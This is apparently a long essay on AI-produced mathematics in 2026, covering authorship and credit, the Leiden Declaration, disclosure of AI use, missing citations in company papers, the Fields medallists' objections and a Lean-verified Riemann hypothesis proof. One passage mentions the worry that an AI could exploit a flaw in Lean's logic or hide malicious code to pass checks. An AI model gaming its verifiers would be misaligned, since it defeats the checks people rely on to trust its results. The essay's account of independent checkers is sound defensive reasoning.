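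They had planned to spend those weeks writing. Their proof had passed the Lean check on 22 August, and they could have posted it that day to establish priority. They waited because, as Buckmaster told OpenAI on 3 September, they wanted people to read a mathematical argument before a formal certificate. Four days later they posted everything in a hurry, and Buckmaster apologised that the Euler paper "can only be described as AI slop". Anyone in the same position now has a strong reason to publish the Lean file as soon as it compiles and to tell nobody beforehand.

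## Authorship and credit for earlier work

A mathematician who signs a paper normally claims the result, agrees to answer for any errors, and vouches that the paper credits the people whose ideas it uses. When an AI model finds the proof, these roles can be split. A company's staff may answer for an argument they did not think of, and the main idea may come from a paper that nobody has cited. OpenAI's proposal that Tristan Buckmaster write up a Navier–Stokes proof he had not found would have split them in another way.

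Authorship, responsibility and attribution are separate issues, though people often confuse them when arguing about AI and credit. A paper can name its authors truthfully but omit a reference to earlier work, or give complete references without making clear who will correct a mistake.

### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025, about 60 people from ten countries met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden to discuss how machines are changing mathematical research. They included mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. A working group of sixteen spent the next eight months writing the 11-page *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) and published it on 2 June. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI in the group, told Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, that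 he had probably never seen so much debate over such a short text. The International Mathematical Union, the main global organisation for the field, has endorsed the declaration, and at least 2,616 people have signed it.

The drafters hold that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". Human authors alone answer for a paper's correctness and for the completeness and accuracy of its citations. Because models are known to attribute ideas badly, the drafters expect authors to search for the sources that made a result possible. Authors who cannot trace them satisfactorily should say so in the paper.

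The drafters also want every paper to have a section disclosing its computing resources and tools, including language models, proof assistants such as Lean, and other mathematical software. Referees who use AI should disclose it too.

The drafters object that many models depend on training data that developers obtained by exploiting licences written without AI in mind or by violating copyright. They want developers to ask for consent and publishing agreements to let authors opt out. These demands are not quite consistent, because an opt-out rule treats authors who do nothing as having agreed.

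The drafters object to press releases partly because of their timing. Companies seek publicity before other mathematicians can evaluate a result, sometimes without releasing a paper, and the drafters think this exaggerates the tools' role and plays down the human work behind them. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, who convened the group, gave Sloman the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. The company announced in 2024 that the model had solved three difficult competition problems, but its methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later. The drafters accept blog posts as a supplement to peer review, but not as a replacement.

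The drafters ask mathematical societies to take the lead in writing rules for journals, instead of giving publishers their own list. These rules might require a human description of the central argument, formal verification where appropriate, or outside review before submission.

The drafters make two demands of companies. Collaborations between mathematicians and industry should meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of their colleagues, and employees should be free to speak openly about company policy. These demands may not cover a proof that a company's own model finds and its own staff write up. The drafters concede that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. Mathematicians can put pressure on journals, but a company can publish on its own website instead.

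### Who signs

OpenAI listed only "OpenAI" as the author of its paper on the unit distance conjecture. When a post on the blog Computational Complexity named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck objected that the whole company had achieved the result. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who co-writes the blog, agrees with Bubeck about this case in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). He compares OpenAI's paper with one on the Higgs boson whose author line reads only "ATLAS Collaboration" but which lists nearly three thousand people at the end. Fortnow thinks OpenAI should likewise name everyone who worked on the model if it submits its paper for publication.

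OpenAI defended its practice when it announced ten more results in August. It argued that anyone who signed a proof "generated entirely by an AI system" as their own would misrepresent both what the system had done and what human intellectual work is. Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean files, and the company took responsibility for their correctness.

Anthropic published its own disproof of the unit distance conjecture with Claude as the author, and it calls the August result on the zeros of the zeta function "Claude's paper". Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied and validated the argument, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice.

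| Position | Who is the author | Who answers for errors | Who credits earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company | The company, which accepts responsibility for correctness | The company's papers have references, but specialists found gaps in August |
| Anthropic | Claude | Named employees checked the zeta paper, but the announcement makes nobody formally responsible | The announcement names the main sources, and Claude later added historical context |
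| Leiden Declaration | Humans only | The human authors | The human authors, who must search for sources and admit any gaps |

Anthropic's byline is the most literal account of where the argument came from, but Claude has no reputation or job to lose if the proof fails. A company can at least issue a correction, although readers may not know whom to ask for one. The Leiden rule gives them a person to ask. The rule is least convincing when nobody at the company thought of the proof, because either someone takes credit for an idea they did not have or the paper has no author.

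Publishers mostly side with the declaration. Fortnow notes that most of them follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which rules out AI authors because software can't take responsibility, declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes leading computer science journals, goes further and requires each author to be an identifiable human who has made a substantial intellectual contribution and accepts full responsibility for the content. It does not currently allow collective authorship either, so neither "OpenAI" nor "Claude" could be listed as an author in one of its journals. An employee who had rewritten and checked a manuscript might qualify, though someone who had typed a single prompt presumably would not.

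Michael Harris, one of the declaration's sixteen drafters, quotes the ACM's criteria in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. He calls human authorship a political position rather than a consequence of what the word "author" means, and defends it against mathematicians who refused to sign the declaration because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes be its author. Another drafter told Harris privately that it was "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI's staff to take all the responsibility and none of the credit.

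His readers disagreed. One argued that credit for a paper's merits should go to whoever takes the blame for its faults, and that holding software accountable is pointless because accountability makes no difference to it. Another wanted the ACM to allow AI co-authors, with the human authors still responsible for everything, which would at least record who did what. A detailed disclosure statement could record the same thing without changing the rules, but people who cite the paper would see only the human names.

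### When anyone can use the model

Fortnow regards a model as a tool once a company sells it. On this view, someone outside OpenAI who used such a model from the company to solve an open problem, even with one prompt, would have to disclose the model's role but would not have to add OpenAI as a co-author. However, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that several thousand people signed an open letter against a student AI contest at Caltech, partly because they feared that the sponsoring companies would take credit for the undergraduates' work.

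The user's claim to authorship is also open to question. Fortnow imagines writing a paper by email with a student who turns out to have been pasting the emails into ChatGPT and returning its replies. He thinks the student should be removed as an author, but that it would feel strange to call the paper single-authored.

Giovanni Mongardi goes further in a comment that theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted on the social network Mastodon. He argues that in a world where AI proves theorems, it is impossible to claim authorship of any result, because nobody can tell two kinds of mathematician apart. One buys a finished paper, learns its contents and perhaps rewrites it, which everyone objects to. The other puts a known question to a model, understands the answer and writes it down, which some people accept. The argument works best against people who conceal what they did. A buyer has to hide the purchase,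 but a mathematician who publishes the prompt has misled nobody, even if readers decide that the prompt deserves little credit.

In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes that evaluators subtract every part of a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, including parts that a person did by hand. The author gets credit for what is left, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating a concept or taking responsibility for the mathematics. An advantage is that this treats people who use AI and people who avoid it alike. But the amount left shrinks whenever the tools improve, so a lemma that took someone six months to prove could earn credit in the spring and none by the autumn. Evaluators would also need to know what the tools could do while the author was working, and in 2026 that changed every few months.

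The Oxford mathematician András Juhász separates the value of a theorem from the achievement of proving it. He writes on Proofs and Prompts that he does not see why the public should prefer a purely human solution to an AI-assisted one, though a human proof can still have value as a human achievement, much as handcrafted goods do. On this view, a mathematician who says openly that a model did most of the work loses only the admiration people reserve for unaided work.

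### Why a model's sources are hard to trace

An author who borrows an idea can usually remember, or at least work out, where it came from. Training leaves a model with no such record. A model's output depends on billions of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them slightly after each batch of text. In simplified form, a batch x changes the parameters θ to

θ − η∇L(θ, x),

where L measures how badly the model predicts the text, ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, and η is a small step size. Every paper in the training data changes the same numbers, and later papers change them again. The finished model contains the combined effect, with no label on any part of it.

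A model can often name the source of an idea, because many texts mention the two together. But it generates the name in the same way as the rest of its output, so the reference may not exist. A model with internet access can search for sources after it has found a proof, but it then has to recognise which steps somebody might have published before, possibly in different notation.

Juhász compares a model that has a conversation in its training data to a mathematician who hears an idea, forgets the conversation and later "independently" rediscovers the idea. He does not claim that this happened with Navier–Stokes. Forgetting a source is an occasional lapse for a person but the usual result of training for a model.

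The August announcement provided two examples. One of the ten results improves the upper limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. It builds on a method of Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, in which a function that satisfies certain conditions gives such a limit. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) reports that the first new idea in OpenAI's account of how the work came together is to apply the Mellin transform, the integral ∫₀^∞ xˢ⁻¹f(x) dx, to these functions. The same step appears in section 5 of a paper that he and a collaborator posted in 2016, which OpenAI did not cite.

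Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, was deeply impressed by the theorem. He suggests that the omission happened either because OpenAI was careless or because its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer find the right citations. He would like to believe the model was at fault, but a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" returned the 2016 paper as its first result. An hour later, OpenAI's document ranked above it. Mathematicians who look up the idea may now find OpenAI's version first and cite that. As of 16 August, OpenAI had not replied to Miller.

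The other example is the non-sofic group. According to Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the key step combined ideas from two papers Andreas Thom co-wrote, published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI had announced that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, a claim it later corrected. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, said that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas in the paper, but that "the big PR machine" did not care about being completely accurate. Thom described the result as "creative and at the same time elementary".

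Miller told Howlett that the omissions looked systematic and pointed to research misconduct. The published evidence does not establish that. Misconduct normally involves intent or recklessness, and Miller's own letter leaves open the possibility that the model failed to find its sources. But the omission was easy to prevent, since a specialist noticed it within two pages and a four-word search would have confirmed it. OpenAI's promise to answer for the correctness of its proofs does not cover missing citations, because a proof can be correct without citing anyone. The Leiden drafters included citations in authors' responsibilities to address this sort of case.

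Checking that a result is new is different from tracing the ideas behind it, since a search for the same theorem may miss an old lemma that was used for something else. Before writing up its theorem on the zeta function, Claude had its subagents download 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found the result. Anthropic's announcement also names the main works the proof depends on, including a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri and a recent series of papers by Goldston and others. Even so, Claude had to revise its paper to add more historical context.

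A Lean file cannot show all the earlier work that deserves credit. It records every formal result that a proof uses, but if a model re-proves a lemma from a 2016 paper from scratch, the file contains the lemma without any reference to the paper.

Poor writing makes borrowed ideas harder to spot, because specialists have to find the important idea before they can recognise whose it is. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen examined another of the ten results and asked to hear from experts who found its calculations familiar. He complained that the paper presenting the result explains routine preparations at length, then introduces what he considers the crucial step deep in section 4, as if it were obvious.

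All this takes time, which a company in a race does not want to take. If tracing the sources of one paper took a specialist one day, tracing those of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October would take more than three working years. OpenAI could hire several specialists, but together they would need to know dozens of fields. Volunteers have started doing some of this work, which the Leiden drafters assign to a paper's authors. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) describes a public repository that Terence Tao announced on 24 October, where mathematicians can annotate and revise OpenAI's papers in their own specialities and repair incomplete citations.

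### How many papers disclose AI use

Early evidence from across the sciences suggested that asking authors to disclose AI use had little effect. He and Bu (2025) examined 5,114 journals and found that 70% had adopted AI policies, most of which required disclosure. The use of AI writing tools grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. He and Bu also analysed the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 (about 0.1%) explicitly disclosed AI use.

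Mathematicians now disclose their use of AI far more often. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, opened all 152 new papers listed from 14 to 18 September 2026 in two categories of arXiv, the main server for mathematics preprints. He chose classical analysis and representation theory because he follows them for his own research, and he included papers cross-listed from other categories.

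| Statement in the paper | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 43 | 85 (55.9%) |
| No AI used | 2 | 4 | 6 (3.9%) |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 8 (5.3%) |
| AI used for mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 (34.9%) |
| Total | 76 | 76 | 152 |

Because 85 papers have no statement, the true share that used AI for mathematics could be anywhere from 35%, if none of those 85 did, to 91%, if all of them did. De Bie thinks the reported figure is probably an underestimate, which seems likely, but his count cannot narrow the range much. Only six papers explicitly ruled out AI, so the lack of a statement does not show that a paper was written without it.

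De Bie also wrote individually to everyone who had written one of the papers, about 300 people, asking them to add a statement or congratulating them on the one they had. When he published his results, he had received 33 replies, a few of them AI-generated. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers, while others refused on principle to name the model they had used.

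The share of mathematics preprints on arXiv that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to a larger count in Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, published by Epoch AI. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research in August. De Bie's comparable figure for mid-September, counting every kind of use, is 40%, but his two categories may not be typical. These figures don't show how much of the rise comes from mathematicians using AI more and how much from their being more willing to admit it.

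Journals are likely to raise the share. Springer has told a journal board on which De Bie serves that AI statements will be compulsory for all new submissions by the end of the year.

### The case for compulsory detail

In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, calls for every journal and conference in the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosures of AI use. His main evidence comes from refereeing for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that received about 50% more submissions than expected. Of the 42 papers assigned to him, at least 12 were of low quality and relied heavily on AI. Half of those were easy to reject. The others were harder to detect, and one received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages but not the later proofs, which had no substance.

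The people who submitted one paper under their own names admitted that they had never read it, so none of them was taking responsibility for its contents. A language model had written the whole paper, and they wanted to see whether it would get past human referees. They also planned to use the referees' comments to train their model.

SODA already required authors to disclose their use of AI, but Kretschmer found the rule too vague to be useful. Authors who broke it wasted referees' time and rarely faced any penalty, and few of the honest ones gave enough detail to help. His experience is therefore stronger evidence for precise rules and enforcement than for a disclosure requirement in itself, and the figures from He and Bu support the same conclusion. Kretschmer accepts that disclosure will not solve every problem. Someone who submits a paper they haven't read may well lie about how they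 produced it, but a specific false statement is easier to punish than a vague one.

CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors who post unchecked model output on arXiv risk a year's suspension. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, says this requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a citation to a paper that does not exist. The rule would not catch an author whose model used a real source without citing it, because that is much harder to prove.

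De Bie and Guo disagree about how much a statement should contain. De Bie wants authors to name the models, the theorems or sections they used them for, and whether the models explored, proved or reviewed. He also wants them to disclose any funding or early access from an AI company. Guo would normally describe what the tools did, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof, without advertising a product. Guo has a point about advertising, but naming the model lets other mathematicians find out when its training data ends, and so which papers could have been in it. If the authors also mark the steps that came from the model, specialists know where to check for ideas that somebody else had first.

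## Whether solving problems is a stand-in for understanding

Three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medalists declared that AI companies were harming mathematics by using its problems as benchmarks. Better citations would address only part of their complaint. They argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be valuable mainly because somebody had to understand something new to find it, and that this is no longer true.

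Tao wrote that the declaration grew out of a week of discussions among the signatories. They skipped the kind of long consultation that produced the Leiden Declaration because they thought the matter was urgent. The signatories range from Pierre Deligne, a medallist in 1978, to Yu Deng, a medallist in 2026. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

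Tao's name attracted particular notice. Howlett points out in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that he had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier. Two days before the declaration, Tao wrote that the situation had deteriorated markedly and that companies were racing to build powerful, autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society".

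### The argument of the declaration

The declaration is partly an appeal, but it contains an argument with roughly five premises:

1. The main goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding, and solving problems is a means to that goal.
2. Until recently, the solution of a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then study, simplify and teach.
3. AI can now produce a solution without any person gaining those ideas.
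4. Companies announce their solutions in a rush, without the careful writing and citation that would help others to learn from them.
5. Solutions that arrive faster and faster in this way can ruin problems that would otherwise have led people to new ideas.

The medallists conclude, without hedging, that the push to solve problems as a benchmark is detrimental to mathematics. They are more cautious about how the harm comes about, writing that mass production "could destroy fertile ground" and that forgetting the real goal "may turn the tool against" it. But they think AI could enhance and speed up real mathematical study, and that the outcome depends largely on the people who control it.

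Solving a problem has not always brought insight. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases, and many mathematicians complained that they had learned little from the proof. But such proofs were rare, and work on famous problems generally led to new ideas, often long before anyone solved the problems. For example, failed attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem helped develop algebraic number theory in the nineteenth century.

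### Goodhart's law

The medallists describe an instance of Goodhart's law, though they do not mention it by name. Charles Goodhart, the British economist it is named after, observed in 1975 that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down once governments relied on them for control. People usually state the law more generally, saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, pupils at a good school tend to do well in exams. If a government pays schools by exam results, teachers can drill their pupils on past papers, and results will rise faster than learning.

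A measure fails when someone finds a way to raise it without achieving the goal. AI developers know this from contaminated benchmarks. Open problems are largely safe from this failure as tests of a model. But mathematicians took a solution as a sign of what people had learned, and AI can produce one without people gaining that understanding. Sanderson likewise writes that proofs lose their value as a proxy for understanding once someone can generate them without it.

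A fall in the share of solutions that people can explain does not mean that there is less understanding than before. As an invented example, suppose mathematicians solve ten major problems a year, and nine of the solutions come with an explanation others can learn from. If AI then solves another 40 and people manage to explain eight of those, the number of explained solutions rises from nine to 17, while their share falls from 90% to 34%.

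| Situation | Problems solved | Solutions explained | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians work alone | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| AI solves 40 more and mathematicians carry on | 50 | 17 | 34% |
| AI solves 40 and mathematicians stop solving problems | 40 | 8 | 20% |

If mathematicians carry on as before, a solution becomes much weaker evidence of understanding, yet the number of explained solutions almost doubles. That number falls below its old level only if mathematicians' own work nearly disappears. In reality, explaining AI's proofs and solving problems are linked, because the people who explain the proofs are mostly the same people who would otherwise be solving problems. The medallists are clearly right that solving problems has become a worse measure of understanding. To show that understanding itself has suffered, they would also need to show that people now understand less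 than they would have without the companies' race.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Ten weeks after the declaration, the most famous of these problems was solved. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeta function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … (for s greater than 1),

and it also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p. This double identity lets mathematicians turn facts about where the function is zero, once they have extended it to complex numbers, into facts about primes. They have long had a good estimate of the number of primes up to x, known as li(x). If the hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate is at most √x · log x / (8π) once x is above a few thousand. There are 455,052,511 primes up to ten billion, and li(x) is too high by about 3,100. The hypothesis guarantees an error below about 92,000,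 and gives a similar guarantee however far one counts.

Few people expected a proof soon. In October 2026, Tao said on the Numberphile podcast that a team of humans and AI might solve the problem by 2050, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, the number theorist at Anthropic who had worked with Tristan Buckmaster on the Euler equations, announced a proof he had found with Claude in about six weeks.

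The approach builds on work by Sergei Stepanov, who in the 1960s found an elementary way to prove an analogous statement about equations in finite number systems. To count the solutions of an equation, Stepanov built a second polynomial that has a zero repeated m times at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros when repeated zeros are counted separately, so the equation has at most D/m solutions. The method needs repeated zeros to give a good bound, and nobody knew what could replace them in a problem about ordinary whole numbers.

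Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to imitate repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts. Theta lifts are operations that carry certain highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another. The chain has to be extremely long, with a length that grows like √X for a sum over the primes up to X.

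Alpöge released Lean code without a paper. The code has 175,187 files, containing about 17 million lines, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and almost no comments. It is about seven times the size of Mathlib. It also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …, just as the zeta function is used to study primes as a whole.

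Alpöge had also tried to produce a version in ordinary mathematical language. He first said that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and that posting such unreadable "slop" would be inappropriate, but three days later he admitted that the figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would take a specialist more than three years to read at 50 pages a day. It also quotes Alpöge as saying that he had assumed he couldn't produce anything readable anyway.

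### What the machines checked

The checks went much faster. On the day of the announcement, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that every file compiled and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate checker, nanoda, written by other people in another programming language, accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

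Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Two of the checkers that accepted the proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can never accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities point out that this also addresses the worry that AI could exploit a flaw in Lean's logic. They ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the source files could not have interfered.

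Because the proof has been shown to be correct, it is an unusually clear test of the medallists' third premise, that AI can produce solutions without people gaining the ideas behind them. Two days after the announcement, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. Alpöge said he had not mastered large parts of the mathematics.

A written account alongside the code might not have solved the problem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match its written proof. When the two differ, people may study a written argument that no machine has checked while relying on a check of a different argument.

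But people did understand some of the ideas. Alpöge could describe the role of the theta lifts in a few sentences, and number theorists immediately began to discuss what they might lead to. By his account, he had also recognised a version of Stepanov's method, without the repeated zeros, in one of OpenAI's earlier results. If so, he learned something from an AI's proof and used it to help prove a much more important theorem.

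### From 17 million lines to a readable account

Volunteers immediately tried to shorten the code. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, describes the project rh-trim, which found that only 6.6% of the code belongs to the final argument. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, including whole theories that Mathlib had lacked. Deleting everything the main theorem did not use removed only about 8% of the lines, and the shortened version never compiled.

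A complete rewrite worked far better. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted two versions he had written with colleagues and Claude. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. The other has about 300,000 lines and is meant for people to read, with notes and a guide to the argument. An ordinary computer can build the compact version in an hour or two, whereas the original took a powerful server 21 hours.

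Jay estimates that a proof of this size corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, based on Alpöge's joke figure of 250,000 pages for the original. With 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither result is reliable, since compressed code probably needs more explanation per line, but either would be a normal length for a major theorem.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has made the most detailed attempt at a readable account. His working guide, written with the help of AI tools from three companies, grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces this inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical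 terms, none of which it fully proves. Rubinstein also tested Sernau's compact version, which six different checkers had accepted by 26 November.

On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a shorter derivation that builds on the work of Sernau and Rubinstein. It too deduces the hypothesis from an estimate for a sum over primes and leaves a crucial bound unproved. So two weeks after the announcement, people could understand why such an estimate would imply the Riemann hypothesis, but they did not yet have a complete human-readable proof of the estimate. The machine had proved that part, which is probably where most of the difficulty lies.

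Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

Two weeks is also a very short time to digest a theorem of this kind. After Perelman posted his work on the Poincaré conjecture, other mathematicians needed about three years to publish full accounts of it. But Perelman could answer questions about his argument, and he lectured on it in 2003. The people trying to understand the Riemann proof have no such author to ask, but they have Claude and a version of the proof in which they can look up every step.

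### Whether the proof contains new insight

A slow start would matter less if there were little to learn from the proof. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in it. He compares Claude's approach to how the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, by searching much further ahead than a person could. In March 2026, Tao had said that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before.

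Zador says he is not a mathematician, and his map of the proof comes from an automatic analysis. The comparison with chess also fits Alpöge's account poorly, since the chain of theta lifts is at least an unexpected use of known tools. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres quotes from Quanta Magazine, said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. An argument that combines so much number theory may well contain a connection of the kind Tao had in mind.

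If Zador is right, the medallists lose less than they fear in this case, but their second premise fails in a different way. Solving even the most famous problem in mathematics would not have required a major new idea, so mathematicians would have been wrong for decades to treat a solution as a sign of one. If the proof does contain a major idea, people still have to extract it. The current evidence is not enough to tell which is true, but a good simplified proof probably would be.

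### Is understanding the goal?

Timothy Gowers begins *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) with a story that supports the medallists. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and looked at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are 6 and 6. He noticed that repeatedly taking gaps between nth powers always leads to a constant, n × (n − 1) × … × 1. This did not prove the theorem, but when he later studied polynomials, he understood them much better because he had found the pattern himself.

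Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but disagrees that solving problems is only a tool. He places mathematicians on a spectrum, which he first described in an essay a quarter of a century ago. Some mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. Others mainly want to understand and value problems because they lead to understanding. Gowers thinks this variety has been good for mathematics, and he does not want to tell many of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament is wrong.

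Jacob Tsimerman did not sign either. Gowers writes that his own attitude is very similar to the one Tsimerman "beautifully articulated" in a reply to Daniel Litt on X. Tsimerman had joined OpenAI by then. Gowers has had early access to some of OpenAI's models and free use of others, but says the company has never paid him.

Gowers corrects the first premise, but his account may make the medallists' fears more plausible. If some people seek understanding mainly to solve problems, a machine that solves the problems takes away their main reason to seek it. He gives the example of his own group in Cambridge, which studies how people find proofs so that computers can learn to do the same. Language models now prove interesting theorems without any of the group's insights, so the group has lost one of its main motives for the work. Gowers still thinks the work is worth doing for its own sake, but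 not everyone in that position will carry on.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In his reply, published by Proofs and Prompts, he argues that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their minds about what counts as understanding, and even as a proof, coming to accept symbolic calculation, numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems whose proofs they have never studied. Nguyen concludes that expertise is "selective", and that verified machine proofs simply add to what mathematicians can use.

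This describes how individuals work well, but a mathematician who cites a theorem without studying it normally relies on somebody else having studied it. The classification is too long for one person, but different people understood different parts of it. The Riemann proof had parts that nobody understood when Alpöge announced it. Nguyen's argument would apply more fully once every part of a machine proof had someone who could explain it, which is roughly what Rubinstein and others are working towards.

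Nguyen also compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge and is now a routine job for satellites, a change nobody regrets. The comparison works well for people who only need the answer, such as sailors who wanted to know where they were. Many number theorists are in a similar position, because thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. The results that need only the versions now proved have become unconditional. People already understand the arguments that lead from the hypothesis to these results, so the proof has added to their understanding even though nobody could read it.

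De Toffoli and Duede take the opposite view in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that what Alpöge released is not a proof because a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Mathematicians can use the word this way, but the definition does not change what anyone knows. The Riemann hypothesis is true, and the results that depend on it stand, whether or not we call the code a proof. The definition also hides the useful distinction between whether a proof is correct and whether anyone has understood it.

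### What universities already rewarded

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but was "completely dissatisfied" with their declaration. In a reply that appeared alongside Nguyen's, he says he thinks it naive to complain that companies have different goals from mathematicians, because nobody had reason to expect anything else from commercial firms. He adds that several prominent mathematicians, especially Tao, had spent years encouraging their colleagues to engage with AI.

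Doğan's main objection is that universities have always rewarded output. Departments count papers and citations, hiring committees judge young researchers by their publication lists, and journals compete for results. It would be strange, he writes, to spend decades building a system that rewards output and then "blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient at producing it". He thinks 25 Fields medallists wasted a chance to use their authority to demand a change in these rewards.

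Doğan's criticism of the declaration is fair, since the text says only that the profession will have to adapt "in several ways" and doesn't name any. But the criticism applies less to some of the signatories. In his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer, before the declaration, Tao had called on mathematicians to "decrease the emphasis that our culture places on proof generation", and especially on being first. He wanted more emphasis on what he calls proof digestion, which includes explaining, refereeing and simplifying results, as McBurnett recounts. Tao also republished Gowers's reply on his blog and, a day later, Sanderson's proposal to reward explanations.

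His argument also changes where Goodhart's law applies. If mathematicians had already made proofs the target of their own careers, proofs had begun to fail as a measure of understanding before any company used them. AI made this failure much more visible by producing proofs that nobody could mistake for a sign of understanding. If a company stopped using open problems as benchmarks, those incentives would remain, and mathematicians could still use commercial models to write as many papers as they liked.

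Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, conclude that the profession should move away from what they call an "ownership culture", in which mathematicians are known for the results they were first to prove. They would judge mathematicians' ability more by talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring, and less by papers alone. Publishing a theorem no longer shows that a candidate understands it, but a committee can probably tell by questioning the candidate for two hours.

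Litt, of the University of Toronto, also expects institutions to decide the outcome. In an August talk, he described a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics, but the way universities are organised causes human understanding, and perhaps mathematical progress, to stall. *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026) calls this "plausibly the default if academic mathematics does not adapt". But Litt does not think it will happen, and claims that "we can deepen human understanding" even as producing interesting mathematics comes to depend on it less.

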